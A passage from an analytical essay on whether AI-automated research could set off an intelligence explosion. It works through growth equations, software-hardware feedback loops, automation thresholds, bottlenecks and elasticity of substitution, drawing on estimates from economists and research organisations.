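Drexler's supporters can point out that adding a missing skill to a collection of services is much easier than adding it to a single mind. The operators can train a new specialist, hire people or buy the service from another company, without changing the other parts. Human science has progressed this way for centuries, although individual scientists are very uneven in their abilities.

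People who argue for balanced improvement can reply that some person or system still has to do each necessary task. If no available person or system can tell a promising research direction from a poor one, dividing the work among many specialists will not help. The startup founder's worry about uneven models then applies to the specialists as a group.

This reply seems correct, but it supports a weaker requirement than the original one. The system needs an adequate source of each essential skill, but its individual members can be very uneven. How much weaker the requirement is in practice depends on whether the members have different weaknesses. Human specialists have had different educations and careers, so one often knows what another doesn't. If a company builds all its services from the same model, or trains them all on work that a program can mark, they are likely to share many weaknesses,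 and adding more of them will not supply the missing skills.

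## Can gains in separate fields keep one another going?

Progress in one field can make up for slowing progress in another. Faster chips let software researchers run more experiments, and better AI software can help engineers design faster chips. Even if neither field could keep accelerating alone, the two together might. An AI would then need to be of some use in both fields, but not equally good at them.

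In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model the economy as a network of fields that speed one another up. They work out how strong the links between fields must be for growth to keep accelerating.

### Two fields that help each other

The simplest network has two fields. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do. Let *H* be the level of hardware, meaning how much computing power a given sum of money buys.

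dS/dt = S^(1−βS) × H^φS

dH/dt = H^(1−βH) × S^φH

Each line is the one-variable equation from the first section with an extra factor for the effect of the other field. As before, βS and βH measure how fast progress gets harder as each field advances. φS and φH measure spillovers, or how much gains in one field speed up progress in the other. If φS is 0.4, a one per cent improvement in hardware makes software progress 0.4 per cent faster.

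When both β are positive, each field would slow down if left alone. Whether they can accelerate together depends on what happens when a gain travels round the loop:

1. A one per cent rise in software cuts software's growth rate by βS per cent. Hardware has to rise by βS/φS per cent to make up for this.
2. Hardware's growth rate would also fall as hardware improved. To prevent that, software has to rise by βH/φH per cent for each one per cent rise in hardware.
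3. The original one per cent rise in software therefore calls for a rise in software of (βS/φS) × (βH/φH) per cent.

If the last figure is below one per cent, the original gain was more than enough, and both growth rates can rise together. The condition for an explosion is therefore:

βS × βH < φS × φH

Suppose both β values are 0.5 and both fields start at a level of 1. The table shows what happens with different spillovers, which are the same in both directions. The numbers here and in the next few examples are illustrations, not estimates.

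| φS and φH | S after 5 years | S after 10 years | Yearly growth rate at the start and after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 36 | 100%, 17% |
| 0.4 | 58 | 1,024 | 100%, 50% |
| 0.5 | 148 | 22,026 | 100%, 100% |
| 0.6 | 1,024 | Infinite | 100%, infinite |

With spillovers of 0.4, *S* = (1 + 0.1t)^10. Software improves about a thousandfold in ten years, but its growth rate halves over that time. With spillovers of 0.6, *S* = 1/(1 − 0.1t)^10, which becomes infinite after ten years. Progress is rapid at first in both cases, but the small difference in spillovers determines whether the growth rate falls or rises without limit.

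More research effort does not change whether progress explodes or fades. If both fields progressed ten times as fast from the start, the explosion in the last row would come after one year instead of ten, but progress in the second row would still fade. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches the same result for a single loop, where extra spending or computing power can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying.

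Software and hardware must each help the other to produce an explosion. If φH is zero, software does not help hardware, so hardware slows down as it would alone, and no value of φS can produce an explosion. Even with φS at 2, software would eventually grow only as the tenth power of time. That is a great deal of progress, but its growth rate would keep falling.

### A sustained explosion can be lopsided

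The condition depends on the product of the two spillovers, so a strong link in one direction can make up for a weak link in the other. For example, if both β stay at 0.5 but φS is 0.8 and φH is 0.5, the product of the spillovers is 0.4. This is greater than the product of the two β, 0.25, so both fields explode.

In the long run, software's growth rate settles at 1.3 times hardware's, whatever their starting levels, so *S* grows as *H* to the power 1.3. While hardware improves a thousandfold, software improves about 8,000-fold. Both become infinite at the same moment, but the gap between them keeps widening until then.

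In a more extreme case, φS is 2 and φH is only 0.2. The product is still 0.4, so the explosion still happens, but software improves about 50 billion-fold while hardware improves a thousandfold. An AI that contributed very little to chip research could therefore be part of a sustained explosion, as long as its contribution was not zero and better chips helped software enough.

An initial imbalance can also hide an explosion. With the earlier spillovers of 0.8 and 0.5, suppose that hardware at first grows half as fast as software. Software then slows down, because it can keep its pace only if hardware grows at least 0.625 times as fast. Meanwhile hardware speeds up, and once it is growing fast enough, software accelerates too. Someone who watched only software during the first phase might conclude that the process was stalling.

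These results depend on the equations multiplying *S* by *H*, which means that a large enough gain in one can always make up for a small gain in the other. If software and hardware were strong complements, so that plenty of one could not make up for too little of the other, the slower field would limit overall progress.

### Networks of more than two fields

Davidson and colleagues' test works for any number of fields. It starts with a matrix, a grid of numbers that records how much a one per cent gain in each field speeds up progress in every field:

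| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of software progress | 1 − βS | φS |
| Speed of hardware progress | φH | 1 − βH |

For some mixes of gains, such a matrix multiplies every gain by the same factor, called an eigenvalue. Growth explodes if the largest eigenvalue is above one. When both β are 0.5 and both φ are 0.6, a one per cent gain in both fields makes progress in each 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 per cent faster, and the largest eigenvalue is 1.1. Lowering both spillovers φ to 0.4 reduces it to 0.9.

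Hanson's circle of three tools is a network of this kind. If there are no other links, the circle explodes when the product of its three spillovers exceeds the product of its three β values. Suppose each β is 0.5, so their product is 0.125, and the spillovers are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The product of the spillovers is 0.162, so the circle explodes despite its weak link. If the weak link fell to 0.1, that product would be 0.081 and growth would fade.

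The members of a network can be organisations as well as fields. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* models laboratories that learn from each other's papers, share software and hire each other's staff. Suppose two laboratories slow down as research becomes harder, and each recovers 70 per cent of the lost speed through its own improvements. Alone, both would still slow down. If each also recovers 40 per cent through the other's improvements, the total is 110 per cent, and both speed up. Measuring each laboratory separately would miss that acceleration.

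Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop, in which more capable AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. This loop can work without any improvement in algorithms. It can also work inside a single company, when revenue from better models pays for more computing power. AI that is useful in ordinary work therefore helps fund AI research, even if its skills are irrelevant to designing AI.

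### How much work would AI have to automate?

Davidson and colleagues combine the links between technologies with the economic loop. Their full model has four sectors: ordinary output, software research, hardware research and general research, which raises productivity in the rest of the economy. AI does a share *f* of the tasks in each sector that people used to do. Growth becomes explosive if:

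fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/(βA × ℓ) > 1

The letters *Y*, *S*, *H* and *A* stand for output, software, hardware and general research, and ℓ is labour's share of income.

Each term measures how much of a one per cent increase in AI workers comes back through one sector. In the software term, one per cent more AI workers supply fS per cent more software research. Each one per cent gain in software raises the research needed for further progress by βS per cent, so the extra research can support software that is fS/βS per cent better. The same chips can then run fS/βS per cent more AI workers. The hardware term works the same way. The other two terms measure the growth in output, which pays for more chips. Labour's share appears in the last term because higher productivity also leads to more investment in ordinary machines and buildings, which raises output again.

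The paper's calibration, which uses historical data on how much research each field has needed, puts β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. This means that the difficulty of finding new ideas has grown far more slowly in hardware than in the other two. If labour receives about 60 per cent of income, each percentage point of automation in hardware research contributes five times as much as one in software research and about nine times as much as one in general research.

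| Where AI automates tasks | Share needed for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Everywhere | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | 100%, which only just reaches the threshold |

In the last row, βS is exactly 1, so full automation of software research gives steady exponential growth. Growth would explode if βS were slightly lower and fade if it were slightly higher. A little automation in other sectors would also make growth explode. In one of the paper's simulations, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in every other sector. The terms of the condition then add up to about 1.33, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

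Automation below the threshold can still matter a lot. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain-language account of the research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The effect rises steeply near the threshold because each round of gains produces another almost as large. Even past the threshold, output could take many decades to become infinite if the links are only just strong enough.

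The 13 per cent threshold depends heavily on hardware, which supplies about two-thirds of the total when AI automates every sector equally. If progress in chips became as difficult as progress in software, the threshold would rise to about 28 per cent. This could happen as chips approach their physical limits, and the equations don't include those limits.

### When people still do the remaining tasks

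These thresholds also assume no strong bottlenecks. The model lets a large increase in some tasks make up for slow growth in others. If AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in a sector, an enormous increase in that work can raise the sector's output without limit, even if the number of people doing the other 87 per cent hardly changes. This is hard to believe of many kinds of work, since a laboratory that could write unlimited code but run no more experiments would not make unlimited discoveries.

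Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, and extend the model to include them. As AI workers become abundant, each one per cent increase in their number raises output by less, because the tasks that only people can do limit total output. The links in the network weaken, and growth trails off. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening".

Automating new tasks works against the dampening, because it removes bottlenecks and strengthens the links again. The paper finds that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. An explosion requires AI to keep learning new tasks, because a fixed level of automation, even a high one, could produce only a growth spurt. For uneven AI, this condition is much more demanding than 13 per cent, since the tasks left until last are likely to be the hardest for AI to learn.

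### Software, chip technology and chip production

The two-field model treats hardware as a single quantity, but chips can become better or more numerous. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, separates the two. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and other software. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the materials, build the factories and run them.

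| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Changing factories and printing new chips: many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth |

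The probabilities are rough judgements about what would happen if AI had automated the work in question and regulation, conflict and other human obstacles did not interfere.

Forethought expects the loops to start in the order shown. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record their own researchers' work and train AI on it. Chip research is more varied, depends on knowledge that specialists pass on to apprentices, and needs physical experiments. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

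The loop that AI can automate first is therefore the least likely to accelerate on its own. Chip production is the most likely to, because if robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth faster than exponential, unless raw materials become too scarce. But this loop requires the broadest range of abilities, from mining to construction.

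The loops can also combine, which gives the paper its three types of intelligence explosion:

- A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop. It could be the most sudden.
- An AI-technology intelligence explosion needs software and chip technology together. Forethought gives this pair about a 75 per cent chance of accelerating.
- A full-stack intelligence explosion needs all three loops. Forethought gives it about a 90 per cent chance of accelerating eventually, but expects it to start most slowly.

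An intelligence explosion could pass through more than one type. In Forethought's "bumpy" scenario, software improves about a thousandfold before its progress slows. AI progress accelerates again once automated chip research and production take effect. In the "gradual" scenario, software and chip technology are not enough, and the acceleration has to wait for factories. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking, and the other feedback loops take over before progress noticeably slows.

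The type of explosion also affects who would control it. A software explosion could concentrate power in one country, most likely the United States, or even in one company with the most chips and the best algorithms. An explosion that needed better chips would give some influence to the countries that supply the chip industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that needed many new factories might favour countries that can expand industry quickly, including China and the Gulf states.

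### AI in chip design

The chip-technology loop has started to operate, mainly in design. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) discusses uses of AI in chipmaking, from engineers' design software to OpenAI's Jalapeño. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has announced seven specialised AI agents for developing chips autonomously. It plans to make them generally available by the end of 2026, according to *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026).

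The company Architect Labs has gone further with a prototype. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company's AI system took under two weeks to produce the circuit design, verification material and supporting software for an AI accelerator, a chip specialised for running AI. The design already runs a transformer model, but on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so nobody had to make a new chip.

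This is good evidence that AI can shorten the design stage, but weaker evidence that the whole loop can move quickly. Suppose design and manufacturing each take a year. Cutting design to two weeks would make each cycle slightly less than twice as fast, and even instant design would only double the speed.

Ord describes an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff without this limit. Each time chips double in speed, the AI researchers running on them do too, which halves the time to the next doubling. In the model, speed therefore becomes infinite in finite time. The real loop could follow this pattern for a while, but only if the time needed to build machines and print chips fell as fast as the time needed to design them.

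### Could software be enough by itself?

If the software loop could sustain an explosion alone, weakness in chip design and robotics would matter much less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, estimating effort from the number of human researchers. It concludes that software has probably improved faster. If so, each doubling of research effort has produced more than one doubling of software efficiency, which is enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research.

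*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of software for each doubling of research labour, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Within that range, progress could fade quickly or accelerate very rapidly. Under Davidson and colleagues' condition, fully automated software research would be explosive at 1.2 without help from other fields. At 0.4, an explosion would also require AI to automate about 12 per cent of hardware research.

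Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the software loop is now, while people still do part of the work. They measure AI's capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. This rough estimate is below the threshold, but they see ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising.

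Both approaches could overestimate what a much larger research workforce would achieve. The economist Phil Trammell argues that standard growth models ignore how hard it is to divide research among many workers. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory whose owners want to double its productivity. They will not manage it in ten minutes, however many engineers they hire, because the engineers have to find, make and test improvements in sequence.

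Trammell therefore adds another technology to the loop, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as a simulator that can test many changes simultaneously or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. There are three possible outcomes:

- If this technology improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard models are right.
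- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology being researched, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without starting an explosion.

Historical data cannot easily show which outcome to expect. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than the difficulty of coordinating them. If AI researchers suddenly became abundant, coordination could become the greater limit. They might be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can share code and records and don't need years of training. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

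He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion, but thinks the usual evidence for one is incomplete. To fill the gap, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the number of agents that can usefully work together.

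## When does one lagging skill stop the whole loop?

AI may speed up only some parts of software research. In Davidson and colleagues' basic network model, fast progress in those parts could make up for slow progress elsewhere. In models with stronger bottlenecks, the outcome ranges from an early stall to an explosion that continues even though AI never learns to do everything.

### How a growth spurt ends

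Cunningham and colleagues describe a simple case in which making a model involves two processes, and the computing costs of the two add up. Let A₁ and A₂ be the efficiencies of the processes and A the efficiency of the whole:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps improve A₂ but not A₁. Suppose both start at 2. Each process then uses half a unit of computing power, for a total of one unit, and A is 1. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, that process uses only 0.05 units. The total falls to 0.55 units, so A rises to 1.82. Even if the second process needed no computing power, the first would still use half a unit, so A can never rise above 2.

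| A₂ | A | Gain in A from the latest doubling of A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | |
| 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 8 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 16 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 32 | 1.88 | 6% |
| 64 | 1.94 | 3% |

The result is a growth spurt. AI's ability to find further improvements depends only on A, and each improvement in A₂ adds less to A as A₂ runs ahead. A one per cent rise in A₂ raises A by 0.5 per cent at the start, but by only 0.09 per cent once A₂ has reached 20. The spurt can resume if AI starts to improve the neglected process.

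A growth spurt can also end because the process AI is improving has limited room for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out basic calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50 per cent of the chip's potential, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

A spurt goes further if the neglected part was small at first. If the first process had accounted for only 1 per cent of the original cost, A could have risen almost a hundredfold before stalling. Thorstad uses the same calculation to argue that a process can become at most ten times faster if one-tenth of it cannot speed up. A stall may therefore come too late to matter much to people worried about how powerful AI will become.

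### Complements and substitutes

The two processes are complements, because plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which they usually estimate from prices. Here, σ is the percentage by which laboratories increase computing power per researcher when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing power. At σ = 0, they don't change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power. Inputs are complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

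The standard formula for combining two inputs, x₁ and x₂, into research output R is:

R = (x₁^((σ−1)/σ) + x₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below one, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so as x₁ grows, its term shrinks towards zero and R approaches x₂. Cunningham and colleagues' formula is the case where σ is 0.5.

How much a lagging input limits output depends heavily on σ. Suppose the two inputs start out equal and one of them becomes unlimited. Output does not rise if σ is 0, because R is then the smaller input. It doubles if σ is 0.5, rises 16-fold if σ is 0.8, rises 512-fold if σ is 0.9, and grows without limit if σ is 1.

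In AI research, σ is fairly high if a laboratory can make up for choosing experiments poorly by running many more. It is close to zero if most experiments are useless without a good idea of what to look for.

### A ceiling on research

Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to research that consists of a great many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and L human researchers do the rest. Even if AI could supply unlimited work on its share of the tasks, total research could not exceed:

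L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Two effects raise this ceiling as AI takes over more tasks. People can concentrate on the tasks that remain, so each gets 1/(1 − α) times as much human work. AI also does so much work on its own tasks that they no longer limit the total. If σ is close to zero, only the extra human work raises the ceiling.

The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone. Tadepalli uses 0.61 as the central value of σ.

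| σ | AI does 50% of tasks | AI does 90% | AI does 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 720 |
| 0.61 | 6 | 370 | 134,000 |

Tadepalli weights tasks by the hours they take. Suppose judging which experiments are worthwhile takes a tenth of researchers' working time, and AI cannot do it, so people still have to. Research could then speed up at most tenfold if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is close to zero, or about 370-fold if σ is 0.61. The speed-up would stall in both cases, but in the second, research would first reach an unprecedented scale.

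Nobody has measured σ for the tasks of AI research. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from a model of AI automation by the research organisation Epoch AI, and considers values from 0 to 0.83.

### Range and efficiency

In this model, an explosion requires the ceiling to keep rising. If the ceiling is fixed, the amount of research stops growing while each improvement is harder to find than the last. Tadepalli asks how fast the ceiling must rise, and what else must improve, if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

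AI can improve in two ways in the model. It can do a wider range of tasks, which Tadepalli calls capability, or it can do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does, which is efficiency. Suppose that a one per cent advance in AI technology:

- raises efficiency by η per cent;
- shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent;
- reduces the growth rate that a given amount of research produces by β per cent, because ideas become harder to find.

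A further number, λ, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. One per cent more research speeds up progress by λ per cent, where λ is at most one. An explosion then requires both of these conditions:

Efficiency: λη > β

Range: λμ/(1 − σ) > β

The division by 1 − σ arises because the ceiling rises by 1/(1 − σ) per cent whenever the share of human-only tasks shrinks by one per cent. The slower of the two kinds of improvement determines the long-run outcome.

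To see why neither can replace the other, suppose the available chips can initially do nine times as much work as the human researchers, and σ is 0.61. The table shows total research as a multiple of what people could do alone.

| Work that the chips can do | AI's range is 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times the human researchers | 4.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 90 times | 5.4 | 64 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

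If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do become the bottleneck. When AI can do only half of all tasks, making it ten times as efficient raises research from 4.2 to 5.4, and no further efficiency gain can raise it above 5.9. Economists call this the Baumol effect. When some tasks become much more productive and others don't, the slow ones take up a growing share of the total cost and eventually determine how fast total output grows.

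If AI improves only in the range of tasks it can do, the amount of AI labour becomes the bottleneck, because the same chips are spread over more tasks. People and chips together can supply ten times the original human effort, and research reaches that limit when AI can do 90 per cent of tasks, so extending its range to 99 per cent adds nothing. Even an AI with no weak skills would not start an intelligence explosion if it never became cheaper to run.

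When both improve, research rises from 4.2 to 64. In this model, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks but never reaches zero. An explosion can still happen if that share shrinks fast enough, so a lagging skill doesn't have to catch up completely to keep the loop going.

### Which condition is closer to failing?

Tadepalli estimates how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles, and makes the same estimate for the ceiling that depends on AI's range. Both numbers must be above one for an intelligence explosion.

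The estimate for efficiency is 1.07. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, only slightly faster than research staff at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year. The estimate for range is 3.45, based mainly on METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power, which the model holds fixed.

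All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence, which is too poor to support a precise figure.

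The comparison between the two conditions is firmer, and it weakens the case for balance. Efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the draws. In 37 per cent, AI's range grows fast enough for an explosion but its efficiency does not, while the reverse happens in only 7 per cent. On Tadepalli's figures, the loop is more likely to stall because AI does too little work per chip on the tasks it can do than because there are tasks it cannot do. The startup founder who spoke of models "getting stuck" was worried about the tasks it cannot do.

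Part of this conflict comes from how Tadepalli defines efficiency. Doing a task better counts as an improvement in efficiency, not in range. If an AI chooses experiments adequately but not well, the whole task is within its range, and its mediocre judgement counts as low efficiency. In the model, AI is also equally efficient at every task within its range. If efficiency rose quickly for coding but slowly for judgement, judgement would take up a growing share of the computing power and could itself become a bottleneck.

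The efficiency data cannot show whether this is happening, because none of the underlying studies measures judgement about research. Half the weight in the estimate goes to a study of how cheaply models can reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, and the other half goes to studies of pretraining and image recognition.

They also disagree. The study of science questions found that efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year, which would put the return at about 1.4. One of the pretraining studies accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold over eleven years, but most of it came from improvements whose benefits depend on scale. Tadepalli uses the rest, about 2.6-fold, as the estimate from this study, which would put the return at 0.1, far too low for an explosion. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether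 an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

### Does AI do every task below its time horizon?

The high estimate for range depends on a strong assumption. Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the share AI can do from time horizons. The calculation assumes that only length makes one task harder than another, so AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

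To estimate how much research work consists of long tasks, Tadepalli fits a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still requires people. After three doublings, about 6 per cent of the original work would be left.

Under this assumption, an AI that could do a programming task that takes a skilled person twelve hours could also do any other twelve-hour research task, including deciding what to study next. This removes jaggedness from the model. Since no skill can lag behind the others, we should expect the model's results to show that a lagging skill is rarely the problem.

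Suppose instead that 5 per cent of research work needs a kind of judgement that AI lacks, however short the task. AI's range would grow as before until it approached 95 per cent of the work, and then longer time horizons would no longer help. However fast efficiency improved, this limit on range would cap research at about 2,200 times the human level if σ is 0.61, 72 times if σ is 0.3, or 20 times if σ is close to zero.

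In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human working time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. This supports Tadepalli's approach of ranking tasks by length alone for the long tasks that matter most. But it also means that an AI can go from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If some of the rapid growth in time horizons since 2023 came from crossing this easier range, that growth is a poor guide to how fast AI will take over longer work.

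A strong average relationship between task length and AI success doesn't show that AI can do every short task. An AI's time horizon is only the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Tadepalli uses Ord's model, in which AI has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person. In that model, an AI with a four-hour time horizon succeeds on 84 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

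The effect on the self-improvement loop depends on which one-hour tasks make up the other 16 per cent. If the AI fails at random, it can try again, provided that someone or something can tell success from failure. But if it always fails at the same kinds of task, trying again will not help, and people will still have to do those tasks.

Success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot settle when one lagging skill would stop the loop. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that they reveal whether the chance of failure stays constant during a task only if the start of a long task is like a short task, and this condition failed in a controlled test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming problems, adds that a time horizon depends on the type of task and on the people whose times it is compared with. An AI could therefore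 have a long time horizon for programming and a much shorter one for research judgement.

METR's tasks also favour AI because they have automatic scoring and a clear scope, and need little outside context. METR rates them on 16 features that make real work messy, such as unclear goals, and the average task has only about three. The sample therefore leaves out much of the work on which people expect AI to lag.

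Tadepalli's curve was also fitted to only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Fitting it to all tasks longer than one hour would reduce the return on range from 3.45 to about 1.4. If σ were also zero, the return would fall to about 0.5, and range would prevent an explosion. Tadepalli's result is therefore good evidence that efficiency could be a bottleneck, but weak evidence that missing skills will not be.

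### Weak links in the wider economy

Economists have much more data on how slow tasks hold back whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and use a σ of 0.3 for the United States, based partly on studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers. They also note that computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent to 3 per cent since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. We should expect this if plenty of computing cannot make up for a shortage of other things.

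With a σ this low, even infinite productivity in one area raises total output only a little. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US output. If AI made software infinitely productive, total output would rise by about 2 per cent if σ were 0.5, and by less if σ were 0.3. If AI did the same for a third of the economy, roughly all the work people do at computers, output would rise by only 18 per cent.

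These figures assume that nothing else changes, so the people whose work AI takes over do not move to the remaining tasks. If they and their equipment moved and were equally productive there, the 18 per cent would become roughly 78 per cent. Tadepalli's ceiling includes this kind of move, which is one reason it looks so much higher. Such moves may be more realistic in a research laboratory, where a programmer can start designing experiments, than in an economy where programmers would have to become nurses or electricians.

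Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support the idea that AI has to keep widening the range of tasks it can do. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. The machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, but the remaining tasks would have limited productivity growth.

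The exact figure is uncertain, partly because Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool, to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. With a σ of 0.1, the loss is smaller but still 57 per cent of the growth.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, in a model where automation speeds up the discovery of ideas and new ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite by about 2060. This explosion never happens if people must always do some essential tasks. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 per cent a year.

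In the slower scenario, growth over the next 75 years rises in much the same way whether AI will eventually do everything or get stuck a few per cent short. A society could therefore be heading for a permanent stall without seeing any sign of it.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to this emphasis on weak links. But people can accept that weak links exist and still disagree about how long they will last. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a scenario from Jones and Tonetti in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than in that scenario, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

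Jones and Tonetti estimate that US businesses have automated just under 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the computer industry about 4 per cent. Tadepalli's central figures imply a much faster rate for AI research, with better software alone automating about 69 per cent of the remaining human work each year. At the historical rates, the range of tasks AI can do would be a far tighter limit than its efficiency, and an explosion in AI research would be impossible.

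AI research could well be automated faster than the economy as a whole, since most of it happens on computers, but its weak links may still be hard to remove. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He concludes that growth will accelerate only when AI has taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

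### When the bottleneck is not a skill

Even an AI that excelled at every research task might have to wait for experiments to finish. Tadepalli's model leaves this problem out because it includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what their experiments use.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ, which describes how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing power. They collected estimates of staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so it should be possible to estimate σ from how the mix of chips and staff changed.

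The estimate of σ depends on whether the input is computing power or the number of experiments close to the size of the best models. With computing power as the input, σ is 2.58, which means that researchers can easily make up for a shortage of it. But the best models grew over the same period, so an experiment close to their size needed more and more computing power. With the number of such experiments as the input, σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this value is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By that estimate, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, and abundant AI labour could not sustain an explosion unless ideas became easier to find over time.

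Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. When they calculated computing prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just low enough to imply that researchers and computing power are complements.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out, as a reason for optimism, that better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute that experiments need, which lets the same chips run more of them. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas on something close to the best current model, better algorithms may not help, because developers will use them to train a more powerful model, and experiments will then have to run on something close to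 that model.

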